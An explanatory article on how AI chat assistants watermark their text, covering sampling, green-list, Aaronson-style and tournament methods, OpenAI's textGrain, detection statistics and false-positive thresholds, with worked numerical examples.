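# Watermarks in the text of AI chat assistants: how they work, what users object to, and whether they are fair

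## What is a text watermark, and how does it differ from other ways of spotting AI text?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that a language model chooses. Readers cannot see it, but a program with the right secret number, called the key, can score a passage for the pattern and estimate how likely it is that the model wrote part of it. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini assistant since 2024. In response to European law, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced its own watermark in August 2026, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced one in October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

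The name comes from the marks in banknotes and is slightly misleading, because the provider adds nothing to the text. The pattern is in choices the software had to make anyway.

### How an assistant produces text

A language model has a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, uses 100,000 tokens as a typical vocabulary size. The model produces text one token at a time. At each step, it takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

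Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) has a handy example, the unfinished sentence "The weather today was cold and…". A model would almost never continue it with "sugary". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.5, "grey" 0.3 and "cloudy" 0.2. (These are made-up numbers, and a real distribution would have a long tail of other words.)

Assistants usually sample, picking each word at random according to the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. This is one reason the same question can get different answers. The words can be pictured on a line from 0 to 1, with "overcast" covering 0 to 0.5, "grey" 0.5 to 0.8, and "cloudy" the rest. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes the word at that point on the line. A draw of 0.63 gives "grey". If the user asks again, the draw might be 0.12, which gives "overcast".

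Developers can make the draw more or less random with a setting called the temperature. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5, "overcast" rises to about 0.66 and "cloudy" drops to about 0.11. At T = 2 they move closer together, to about 0.42 and 0.26. By convention, a temperature of zero means the software skips the draw and always takes the most probable token.

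How much choice there is at a given point also depends on the sentence. Entropy measures this in bits, as the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible tokens. The weather sentence comes to about 1.49 bits, not far below the 1.58 bits of three equally likely words. In another of Anthropic's examples, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", the entropy is about 0.08 bits if "Mathematica" has a probability of 0.99 and one other token has 0.01. Essays have many points like the one in the weather sentence, while arithmetic and computer code have far fewer.

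### Where the key comes in

In ordinary sampling, the number used to pick the next word comes from a random number generator, and nobody records it. A watermark of the kind Anthropic uses changes only where the number comes from. The software feeds the key and the last few words into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. If the key and the words "today was cold and" happen to give 0.63, the assistant writes "grey". Different preceding words give a different number, so "overcast" may come up instead. Over many sentences, "overcast" still comes up about half the time. The key also doesn't push the model towards words it would not have considered, such as "nubilous", Anthropic's example of an obscure synonym. The company traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Some other published methods do change the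 odds between words, as the next section explains.

Someone with the key can later run the same function over the finished text and check whether the words fit the numbers. One fitting word doesn't show that the text is watermarked, since a person might well have written "grey". But a person who has never seen the key is very unlikely to write several hundred words that keep fitting. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look random to everyone at the table, but anyone who compared a list of them with pi would see where they came from.

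Checking a text for a watermark can take little computing power. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, explains that for one of the most common types of watermark, the detector needs the key and the model's way of cutting text into tokens, but not the model itself. Each provider has its own key, so Anthropic's key can't be used to find OpenAI's watermark. Providers have good reason to keep their keys secret, because an outsider with the key could keep editing a marked text until the pattern was gone, or produce new text that carries it.

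A watermark of this kind depends on the model having more than one reasonable word to choose from. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one sensible continuation, so the key can't affect the choice. Code is similar. In an example from Adobe, other software already expects a function named getProduct, so an assistant that called it retrieveItem to suit the watermark would break the program. Proofreading also leaves little room for a watermark, because nearly all the words are the human writer's and only the corrections come from the model.

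A temperature of zero causes the same problem throughout a text. Goedecke points out that a provider then has to go without the mark or override the user's setting. Anthropic warns in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that six of its older models may not reliably carry the mark when a developer changes the temperature, or two related sampling settings, from the default.

### How often a detector is wrong

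A detector gives each text a score and reports a watermark if the score reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly reports as marked. The detection rate is the share of marked texts that it reports as marked. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, since a detector that flagged every text would have a detection rate of 100%.

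Puccetti writes that researchers mostly quote the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, but that a provider with heavy traffic may want fewer than one false alarm in a million. At 1%, a detector run on 10,000 unmarked essays will wrongly flag about 100.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own test results for a current product. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the company's detector found the watermark in about 80% of unedited psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). Detection was substantially worse on mathematics, where there is less freedom in the choice of words.

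### Other marks and other tests

People often confuse the statistical watermark with four other things. The five differ in what a checker needs and in how the evidence gets lost.

| Method | What a check needs | What destroys or defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | The provider's key, and enough text with real choice in it | Thorough rewriting, by hand or with an unmarked model |
| Hidden or look-alike characters | The exact characters of the text, and the pattern to look for | Find-and-replace, retyping |
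| Signed file metadata (C2PA) | The file, and software that reads the signature | Copying the text out, converting or re-saving the file, taking a screenshot |
| Visible "made with AI" label | A person who reads it, and a publisher who put it there | Deleting it |
| Style-based detector | Samples of human and machine writing, or a similar model | Paraphrasing, unfamiliar kinds of text |

Hidden characters have caused the most confusion. Computers store text as numbered characters under a common standard, Unicode, which includes more than a dozen kinds of space as well as characters with no width. A provider could replace every third ordinary space with a slightly narrower one and look for that pattern later. This would work on any sentence, even at temperature zero, because it doesn't depend on which words the model picks. But the pattern would disappear as soon as someone replaced the narrow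 spaces with ordinary ones. A statistical watermark would remain after that change, and even after someone retyped the whole text.

Users had some reason to think that the companies were doing this. In April 2025, Rumi Technologies found narrow no-break spaces in the longer answers of two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. This character looks much like a normal space but keeps the words on either side of it on the same line. According to Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks*, OpenAI told Rumi that the characters were not a watermark but "a quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", a training method that rewards a model for good answers. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 (non-reasoning) outputs U+202F (narrow no-break space) instead of normal spaces*, a user called Patrik asks the company whether the spaces are there for watermarking. In another thread, *Invisible characters break json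 and impossible to debug*, a user of GPT-4.1 describes losing more than two hours to a zero-width character at the end of a data file, and also suspects a watermark.

Aragon Research took the systematic placement of the spaces as a sign that they were not random. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that they were a watermark. A commenter in *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, noticed that the spaces were where a careful typesetter would put them, as in "FY 2025" or "$8.7 billion". A model that had learned typesetters' habits would put them in the same places, and none of these reports found a pattern that depended on a key.

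Goedecke, writing a month before the European rules took effect, was still "pretty sure" that OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes used such tricks. His best evidence was that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used look-alike apostrophes to tag suspicious requests from Chinese users, a practice he says the company has since reversed. Those hidden marks were in requests, not answers. Both companies have since described their text watermarks and say they add no hidden or special characters. So cleaning up odd spaces in a text doesn't affect the watermark, and their absence doesn't show that the text is unmarked.

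Signed metadata is a different kind of evidence, a digitally signed record of where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Under its *Content Credentials* specification, the issuing software signs a set of statements about the file's origin. The record also holds a hash, a short code computed from the content, which no longer matches if the content is changed. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature without a secret key, and the length of the text hardly matters. Puccetti rates the method as near-perfect as long as the record stays attached.

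Metadata is easy to remove. Anthropic attaches it to supported files such as images, but a chat answer is not a file, and people usually copy and paste it. Missing metadata therefore proves little, and OpenAI gives users the same warning about its own files.

There is also a hybrid method, which helps explain why people confuse the categories. C2PA's method for plain text encodes the signed record as a run of invisible characters, so the record stays with the text when someone copies and pastes it. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method uses valid characters in a way that breaks the standard's rules. Like all hidden characters, these can also be stripped out with a few lines of code.

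A visible label is the simplest method and, unlike a hidden mark, tells ordinary readers immediately that AI was used, but it depends entirely on the publisher adding it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the European code of practice makes marking a duty of the companies that supply AI systems, and labelling a duty of those who use them to publish certain kinds of material. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that Claude users get the watermark without any label.

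Style-based detectors, such as GPTZero and Pangram, need no help from the provider. Some learn from large collections of human and machine writing. Others use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, since machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. Anthropic mentions some of the signs such software can detect, including frequent use of the word "quietly". These tools do well on curated test collections, but Puccetti finds that this performance does not carry over to real use, and that paraphrasing defeats them.

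The more basic difference is in how the two methods mistake human writing for AI text. A style-based detector will repeatedly flag the work of someone who writes like a chatbot, whether by habit or by training. (A later section covers whether this happens more to non-native writers.) With a watermark, human text can match the secret key only by luck, and the designers can calculate how likely that is. Goedecke uses the same argument to explain why a company can't simply check how well its own model predicts a suspect text. There are far more texts that Claude might plausibly write than texts that fit the key, so too many human texts would pass for Claude's.

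Style-based detectors have the advantage that they can be tried on text from any source. This includes text from models that anyone can download and run at home, where the user can delete the code that applies the watermark.

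## How is the mark put into the words?

The sampler, the part of the software that picks each token, usually applies the watermark, and the model itself is unchanged. A pseudorandom function turns the key and the last few tokens (the context) into random-looking numbers. The context is a good input because it is still in the finished text when someone checks for the watermark.

What the sampler then does with the numbers varies from method to method, and so does the effect on the odds between words.

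### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), describes a method that divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. Before each word, the sampler uses the pseudorandom numbers to pick the green tokens and makes them somewhat more likely. Blopig's blog post for researchers, *Claude now watermarks its text*, explains a version in which half the vocabulary is green. The list depends on the context, so "grey" may be green after one phrase and red after another.

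The boost goes onto the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before software turns them into probabilities. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. Adding a bonus δ to the logit therefore multiplies the token's weight by e^δ, after which the software rescales everything to add up to 1. With g = 1 for a green token and g = 0 for a red one:

new pᵢ = pᵢ e^(δgᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ e^(δgⱼ)

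In the weather sentence, "overcast" has a probability of 0.5, "grey" 0.3 and "cloudy" 0.2. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's weight by about 7.4. If only "overcast" is green, its probability rises to 0.88, and the other two fall to 0.07 and 0.05. If only "cloudy" is green, its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.65. Over a few hundred words, the text contains noticeably more green tokens than unmarked text would, and a detector can count them.

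Although every word is green half the time, the changes don't even out. Suppose there are two candidates, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and each is equally likely to be green or red. When both have the same colour, nothing changes. When only the likelier word is green, its probability rises to 0.985. When only the other word is green, the likelier word's probability drops to 0.55. The drop is larger than the rise because 0.9 is already close to the maximum of 1. The average over the four colour combinations is 0.83, so the less likely word now turns up 17% of the time instead of 10%.

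The bonus can make factual errors more likely. If a model gives "Mathematica" a 99% probability after "Principia" and a wrong word 1%, the same bonus raises the wrong word's probability to about 7% when that word is green and "Mathematica" is not.

*TextSeal*, a paper from Meta (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), classes green lists as distortionary for this reason. It also lists attempts to fix this. SWEET skips low-entropy tokens and MorphMark shrinks the bonus on them, but both still shift the distribution, though less. DiPMark instead shuffles the vocabulary with a key, which removes the bias on average.

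### Aaronson's rule

Scott Aaronson had found a way round the problem in the autumn of 2022, while working at OpenAI, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested it. Aaronson says in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that he gave many talks on the scheme but never published a paper, because other researchers had already absorbed it by the time he sat down to write one.

Ordinary sampling picks each word with one random number. Taking that number from the key would be enough to write the text, but not to check it for the mark. A checker who computes 0.63 from the key also has to know which word covered that point on the line from 0 to 1. That depends on the model's probabilities, which depend on the prompt, and the checker has neither. When a reader of Aaronson's blog asked how the scheme could work without them, Aaronson replied that this was the main technical problem it solved.

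His solution gives every token in the vocabulary its own keyed number r between 0 and 1. The sampler computes r^(1/p) for each token, where p is the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest result. A checker can later look up r for each token in the text without knowing any p. The chosen tokens will tend to have high values of r.

Suppose one token has p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, and another has p = 0.4 and r = 0.7. Their scores are 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.315, and 0.7^(1/0.4), or about 0.410. The second token is chosen, even though it is less likely. If r had been 0.5 for both, its score would have been only about 0.177, and the first token would have been chosen.

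The exponent preserves each token's odds of being chosen. Since r is below 1, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller, and an unlikely token gets a very high power. Even with a high draw of 0.99, a token with p = 0.001 scores only 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.

That rare tokens seldom win is clear enough, but the rule does something more exact. Over random values of r, token i wins with probability pᵢ, neither more nor less. The proof takes a few lines:

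1. Token i scores below some level x exactly when rᵢ is below x^pᵢ. Because rᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is x^pᵢ.
2. If token i scores x, it wins when every other token scores below x. The chance of that is the product of x^pⱼ over all the other tokens. Their probabilities add up to 1 − pᵢ, so the product is x^(1 − pᵢ).
3. The density of token i's own score at x is the derivative of x^pᵢ, which is pᵢ x^(pᵢ − 1).
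4. Multiplying the density by the chance of winning gives pᵢ x^(pᵢ − 1) × x^(1 − pᵢ) = pᵢ. The x has cancelled out, and adding up over all levels from 0 to 1 leaves pᵢ.

*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Meta, describes the rule as a race. Each token runs a lane of length −ln r at speed p, and the first to finish goes into the text. In the example above, the first token runs 0.693 at speed 0.6 and finishes in 1.155 units of time, while the second runs 0.357 at speed 0.4 and finishes in 0.892, so the second token wins again.

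Once the key, the context and the probabilities are fixed, the rule always gives the same result. The same prompt therefore gets the same answer every time, and Sander and colleagues warn in the first TextSeal paper that a repeated phrase can lock the model into a loop. To prevent this, they used two keys and tossed a biased coin at each step to choose between them. TextSeal2 instead blends the keyed numbers with fresh random ones. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, also builds on Aaronson's rule and uses several hidden keys to vary the answers.

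### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, holds a knockout tournament between a sample of tokens instead of a race between all of them. Anthropic uses "a version of" this method for Claude.

In the smallest tournament, the pseudorandom function gives every token in the vocabulary a score g of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sampler draws two candidates, which may well be the same token, from the model's ordinary distribution. The candidate with the higher g goes into the text, and a coin toss settles a tie.

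The effect on the probabilities follows from adding up the possible matches. The chance that the two candidates are tokens i and j, in either order, is 2pᵢpⱼ. Token i then wins for certain if its score is higher, half the time if the scores are equal, and never if its score is lower. The expression (1 + gᵢ − gⱼ)/2 covers all three cases, so this match contributes pᵢpⱼ(1 + gᵢ − gⱼ). The chance that both candidates are token i is pᵢ², which is the same expression with j = i. Adding up over every j, and remembering that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

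new pᵢ = pᵢ(1 + gᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ)

The sum at the end is the total probability of the tokens that scored 1. If "overcast" scores 1 in the weather sentence and the others score 0, the sum is 0.5. The probability of "overcast" then rises to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, while "grey" falls to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and "cloudy" to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

That looks like the green list's distortion over again, and for this one context and key it is a real shift. The difference shows up in the average. Three words can receive eight patterns of scores, all equally likely:

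| Scores (overcast, grey, cloudy) | overcast | grey | cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The formula makes this hold for any vocabulary. On average, gᵢ and the sum of pⱼgⱼ are both one half, so they cancel and leave pᵢ.

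The cancelling works only when each match has exactly two candidates. With three, a word with probability 0.9 competing against a word with probability 0.1 would be chosen with probability 0.882 on average, a milder form of the shift that green lists cause. A designer might still choose three candidates because the mark would be stronger, but the odds would no longer stay the same on average.

One match leaves only a faint trace, so SynthID-Text plays several rounds, which the literature calls layers. Each layer has its own set of scores. Raschka (2026), in a set of slides on Claude's watermark, shows this by giving every word a signature with one digit per layer, such as 1, 0, 1. Suppose "overcast" has the signature 1, 0, 1, "grey" has 0, 1, 0, and "cloudy" has 0, 0, 1. Three layers need eight candidates, and say the sampler draws these four pairs:

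- overcast and grey
- cloudy and overcast
- grey and grey
- overcast and cloudy

In the first layer, only "overcast" scores 1, so the winners are "overcast", "overcast", "grey" and "overcast". In the second, only "grey" scores 1. The first match is between two copies of "overcast", so "overcast" goes through, and "grey" beats "overcast" in the second match. In the final, "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, so the assistant writes "overcast".

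The number of candidates doubles with every layer, so a tournament with 30 layers would need more than a billion draws per word. Software can skip these draws, because the winners of the first layer behave like fresh draws from the new distribution. It only has to apply the formula once per layer, each time to the previous layer's result. With these signatures, the probability of "overcast" goes from 0.5 to 0.75, then down to 0.64, then up to 0.81. The sampler then makes a single ordinary draw from the final distribution.

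That last draw keeps some variety in the output, since "overcast", at 0.81, is still passed over about one time in five. Adding layers leaves the average over keys at the model's own probabilities, but for any one key it shifts the probability towards a single word and so reduces variety. If two words start level and three layers in a row favour the same one, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.996. With enough layers, the tournament is about as predictable as Aaronson's rule.

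The adjustable amount of leftover chance is a better reason to prefer the tournament than the one Blopig gives, which is that the tournament changes only the sampler and leaves the logits alone. Aaronson's rule does that too. Blopig also notes that Anthropic has not published its settings, so outsiders don't know how many layers Claude's version has or whether it uses two candidates per match.

### Repeated phrases, and three meanings of "non-distortionary"

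Researchers call a watermark non-distortionary, or distortion-free, if it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over keys. Both terms have at least three meanings, because the average can cover a single token, a whole response or many responses together.

The weakest meaning requires only that each possible next token, given the text so far, has the same probability as it would without the mark, averaged over all possible keys. Aaronson's rule and the two-candidate tournament both meet this requirement, as the calculations above show, but green lists do not.

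A watermark can pass this test and still distort a whole response. Suppose the phrase "today was cold and" occurs twice in one answer, with the same probabilities for the next word both times. Without a mark, the chance of "overcast" in both places is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. With Aaronson's rule, the same context produces the same values of r, so the second choice matches the first and the chance of two "overcasts" is 50%. With a one-layer tournament, it is a little over 27% (the average of the squares in the "overcast" column above). Both methods change the odds for the pair, even though each choice taken singly still has the right odds.

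The second meaning rules this out. It requires that every complete response y to a prompt x has its original probability, again averaged over keys. Sander and colleagues write this as

E over keys k of P(y | x, k) = p(y | x)

where the left side refers to the marked model and the right side to the unmarked one.

The standard way to do this is repeated context masking, which comes from the *Nature* paper. The sampler keeps a list of the contexts that have already occurred in the response. It applies the watermark the first time a context occurs. When the context occurs again, it samples with ordinary random numbers, without the key, so the word it picks carries no mark.

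How much this matters in practice depends on the text. Sander and colleagues left masking out of most of their tests of the first TextSeal because, they argued, contexts of three or more tokens rarely repeat. In *TextSeal2*, they write that such repeats are frequent in code and in the long working-out that reasoning models produce. Both claims are probably right about the material they had in mind, and an assistant that people use mostly for programming would repeat contexts often.

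The third meaning concerns many responses generated under one key, as in a real service. It requires the whole batch to be as likely as it would be without the mark. Masking within each response doesn't achieve this, because a context that is new in one response may have occurred in an earlier one. In the extreme case, Aaronson's rule with a fixed key, someone who sends the same prompt twenty times gets the same answer every time, even though that answer, taken alone, is a fair draw. With a tournament, the answers vary but resemble each other more than unmarked ones would.

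A provider could keep the list of used contexts across many responses, but as the list filled with common phrases, fewer words would be left to mark. The third meaning also has a cryptographic version, in which nobody without the key can tell marked from unmarked output with any feasible amount of computing, however many responses they collect. Aaronson credits Christ, Gunn and Zamir with improving his scheme to meet this standard. Their method writes the opening of each response with ordinary randomness until it is long and unpredictable enough that it will practically never recur, then uses that opening as the input for the keyed numbers. Changing the opening therefore spoils the mark in the rest of the response.

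So the term "non-distortionary" is imprecise on its own. Anthropic's statement that its watermark only changes the source of the randomness fits the first meaning and may fit the second. Its public account doesn't mention masking. No method in this family satisfies the third meaning with a single long-lived key without a tradeoff.

### Why facts, sums and code leave little room

The tournament formula also explains, without any extra rule, why a watermark fades where the model gives one token a very high probability. One layer can lower a token's probability from p to no less than p², or raise it to no more than 2p − p². A token at 0.5 can end up anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, but a token at 0.99 stays between 0.9801 and 0.9999, because both candidates are nearly always that same token, which then wins whatever its score.

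Aaronson's rule has the same limit. When it picks a token of probability p, that token's r is 1/(1 + p) on average. For a token with probability 0.2, this is 0.83, well above the average of 0.5 in unmarked text. For the "4" after "2 + 2 =", with probability 0.999, it is 0.5003, so the mark is there but practically undetectable.

Sander and colleagues prove in *TextSeal2* that no distortion-free watermark can get more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes from that token, so a token with almost no entropy can provide almost no evidence. Green lists are an exception only because they can change the answer. When the wording of a passage is nearly forced, a person and a model will write the same thing, as they would when completing "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog."

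Anthropic describes the watermark as using "low-stakes choices", and says that it isn't applied where an exact output is required. This is a fair description of typical text, but the formula in the published method uses only probabilities and doesn't measure stakes. If a model is unsure when Newton's *Principia* was published, and gives 1687 a probability of 0.7 and 1686 a probability of 0.3, the sampler treats the two years exactly as it would treat "overcast" and "grey". A non-distortionary mark doesn't make the wrong year more frequent on average over keys, but it does help determine when the wrong year comes up.

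Opinions differ on how well code can carry a watermark. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) name coding as a typical task with too little entropy for most watermarks, and they designed theirs for such cases. Anthropic also expects code to carry less of the mark, though it can still go into the comments. Aaronson told a commenter that most code should have plenty of entropy, pointing to variable names, white space, and the many equivalent ways of solving a small problem, such as writing c=a+b or c=b+a.

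The difference between these views is smaller than it seems. Most tokens in a program are forced, and a free choice is often free only the first time. After a programmer has called a variable "total", every later use must repeat the name. A long program still contains many first choices, but a ten-line function may contain hardly any.

### What OpenAI has published about textGrain

OpenAI's own method, textGrain, came out on 5 October 2026 with a technical report, *textGrain: Entropy-Calibrated Watermarking for Language Model Text*. The first author is Li Xiang, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, and the corresponding author is the OpenAI researcher Su Weijie.

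Aaronson's rule uses up all the randomness in each choice of token. Earlier methods that keep some of it have strength settings that don't directly show how much is used up. textGrain lets the provider set that amount as a fraction β of each token's entropy, with β = 0 leaving no mark.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, restate the algorithm in mathematical form. For each token it runs as follows:

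1. The key and the context divide the vocabulary into a number of blocks, much like the colours of a green list. The sampler adds up the model's probabilities within each block.
2. The key and the context also fill a table with pseudorandom numbers. The table has one row per block and a fixed number of columns.
3. The sampler spreads each block's probability over the columns so that every column gets the same total. It puts as much probability as it can into cells with high numbers, but the column may not give away more about the block than the fraction β allows.
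4. The sampler selects one column, with equal chances for all, using the key.
5. Within that column, it draws a block with fresh randomness, in proportion to the column's entries, and then a token from that block in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

The third step is a problem in optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the question of how to move goods to where people need them and is applied here to probabilities.

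Li gave a simpler version to a Chinese science newspaper, in an interview by 樊 (Fan) (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a title that means roughly "AI's words now carry a secret sign". The model is completing "The weather today is…" and gives "warm" and "cold" a probability of one half each. With half of the keys, "warm" gets a 70% chance. With the other half, it gets 30%. The example fits into a table with two blocks of one word each, and two columns:

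| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| cold | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the key selects column 1, "warm" has a chance of 0.35/0.50, or 70%. The rows still add up to the model's own probabilities, and since both columns are equally likely, "warm" has a 50% chance when averaged over all keys. The same argument works for a table of any size, so textGrain is non-distortionary in the one-token sense.

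An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy, and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits. The mark has used the other 0.12 bits, so this table needs an entropy budget (β) of about 12%. On the same two words, one layer of SynthID-Text's tournament would use about 9% of the entropy on average, and Aaronson's rule would use 100%.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee say the report builds on the optimal-transport watermarks of Tsur and colleagues and on earlier work that removed the bias from green lists. They also find that textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's rule once people have edited the text heavily. They trace this weakness to the fixed number of columns rather than to the entropy budget as such.

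Watermarking also takes extra computation. Sander and colleagues measured 1 to 3 milliseconds per token for the table calculation in their own implementation, and 0.2 to 0.4 in a stripped-down one. They also found a problem with speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a model. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large one checks them all together, keeps the good ones and replaces the first one it rejects. The large model supplied about a third of the text in their experiments, and those words have to be watermarked too. textGrain's method for doing this yielded about 5% fewer tokens per round of checking. Meta's team was promoting a rival method, so OpenAI's own engineers may well get better results.

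The published algorithm is detailed enough for outsiders to have rebuilt it. The key is secret, however, and Fan reports that only approved researchers and institutions can apply to use the detector. Su said on X in October that OpenAI would release the code later, but it doesn't seem to have done so by early December. Google, by contrast, has released the code for its text watermark, SynthID-Text, for use with Hugging Face, a widely used platform for open models (InfoQ, 2026). Anyone can run that code with their own key, but it doesn't reveal the key that Google uses for Gemini.

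## How does a detector find the mark, and when does it fail?

A detector runs the sampler's keyed function over the finished text to get a score for each token. It then adds up or averages the scores and calculates how unlikely the result would be in unmarked text.

### Counting green tokens

The green list gives the simplest example. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the text has 200 tokens. A writer who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green tokens. The exact number varies by luck, as it would with coin tosses, and its standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) is √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.07. If the detector counts 130 green tokens, then

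z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.24

so the count is 4.24 standard deviations above average. The chance that an unmarked text would score at least this high is about 1 in 100,000. Statisticians call this chance the p-value.

Mistral explains the idea with coin tosses. Someone who knows the seed of a pseudorandom coin can replay its tosses and compare them with a recorded run of twelve. A real coin would match all twelve only about once in 4,000 tries. Text is noisier, because even marked text fits the key only somewhat more often than it would by chance.

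A p-value is the chance that unmarked text would score at least this high. It is easy to mistake for the chance that the text is unmarked, which also depends on what share of the texts being checked are marked. That share matters a great deal for accusations, which a later section covers.

A text of 50 tokens with the same proportion of green would have 32 or 33 green tokens. Unmarked text of that length averages 25, with a standard deviation of 3.54, so z is about 2.1 and the p-value is about 1 in 60. Someone who checked 60 unmarked paragraphs of this length would expect one of them to score at least that high. At 400 tokens, z is 6 and the p-value is about 1 in a billion.

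In general, if a share s of n tokens is green, z = (2s − 1)√n. The excess of green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length. Doubling z therefore takes four times as much text.

The formula treats every token as a separate coin toss, and repetition breaks this assumption. If a song repeats its chorus ten times, a green word in the chorus counts as green ten times. Sander and colleagues therefore score each combination of context and token only once.

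Repetition across documents is harder to handle. Under one key, a stock sentence such as a legal disclaimer gets the same score every time. If that score happens to be high, it raises the total of every document that contains the sentence, so false alarms can cluster in texts that share boilerplate.

### The scores behind current watermarks

With Aaronson's rule, the usual score for a token is −ln(1 − r), where r is the token's keyed number. The score rises steeply as r approaches 1: it is 0.69 for r = 0.5, 2.30 for r = 0.9 and 4.61 for r = 0.99.

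In unmarked text, this score averages exactly 1 per token. The total for n tokens follows a gamma distribution with mean n and standard deviation √n, so a detector can calculate the p-value directly. In marked text, a token that the model gave a probability of one half scores 1.5 on average, and a token with a probability of one fifth scores 2.28. If every token in a marked text of 200 tokens had a probability of one half, the total would be about 300 instead of 200, seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

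OpenAI's detector for textGrain uses the same formula, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee explain. In place of r, it uses a number from the keyed table, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The number is in the row for the token's block and the column that the key selected. The simplest detector for SynthID-Text averages the tokens' 0s and 1s from every layer of the tournament. For unmarked text, the average should be close to 0.5.

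These sums and averages treat all tokens alike, which wastes some of the evidence. The earlier text had 130 green tokens out of 200. If grammar or fact forced half of the 200, about 50 of those forced tokens would be green by chance, which leaves about 80 green tokens among the other 100. A detector that ignored the forced tokens would get z = (80 − 50)/5 = 6 instead of 4.24.

The detector has no record of which tokens were forced. The first version of Meta's TextSeal can estimate this by running a second language model over the text, and then gives predictable tokens less weight. Mistral reports that its weighted detector, TextOrca, finds the mark in more TextSeal outputs than Meta's does. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that OpenAI's simple sum is not the most efficient test for textGrain when a fixed share of the text has been edited, and they propose a better one. A provider could therefore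 improve detection for text already in circulation without changing the mark.

### Choosing the threshold

The table shows how much a stricter threshold costs for an imaginary watermark that makes each token green with a probability of 65%.

| Length | Detection rate at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 39% | 12% | under 1% |
| 200 tokens | 98% | 87% | 30% |
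| 400 tokens | over 99% | over 99% | 90% |

For a 200-token text, the 1% threshold is 117 green tokens and the one-in-a-million threshold is 134. The text with 130 green tokens would be flagged at the first threshold but not at the second. Only a longer text or a stronger mark can lower both error rates at once.

A detector's operator can calculate the threshold from a formula, as above, or set it by testing the detector on unmarked text. *SemField* (2026), which proposes a watermark based on meaning instead of individual words, ran each detector on 10,000 unmarked documents and set the threshold from the sorted scores. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is roughly the 100th highest score. The researchers then measured the false positive rate on 2,000 other documents. This check is needed because the threshold only guarantees the intended rate for texts like those used to set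 it. A list of 10,000 scores is also too short to set a threshold for a false positive rate of one in a million.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) evaluated the version of SynthID-Text in MarkLLM, an open research toolkit, and found a false positive rate of 5.4%. One of the unmarked texts that the detector flagged was a standard typing-test sentence, which had an average score of 0.5656.

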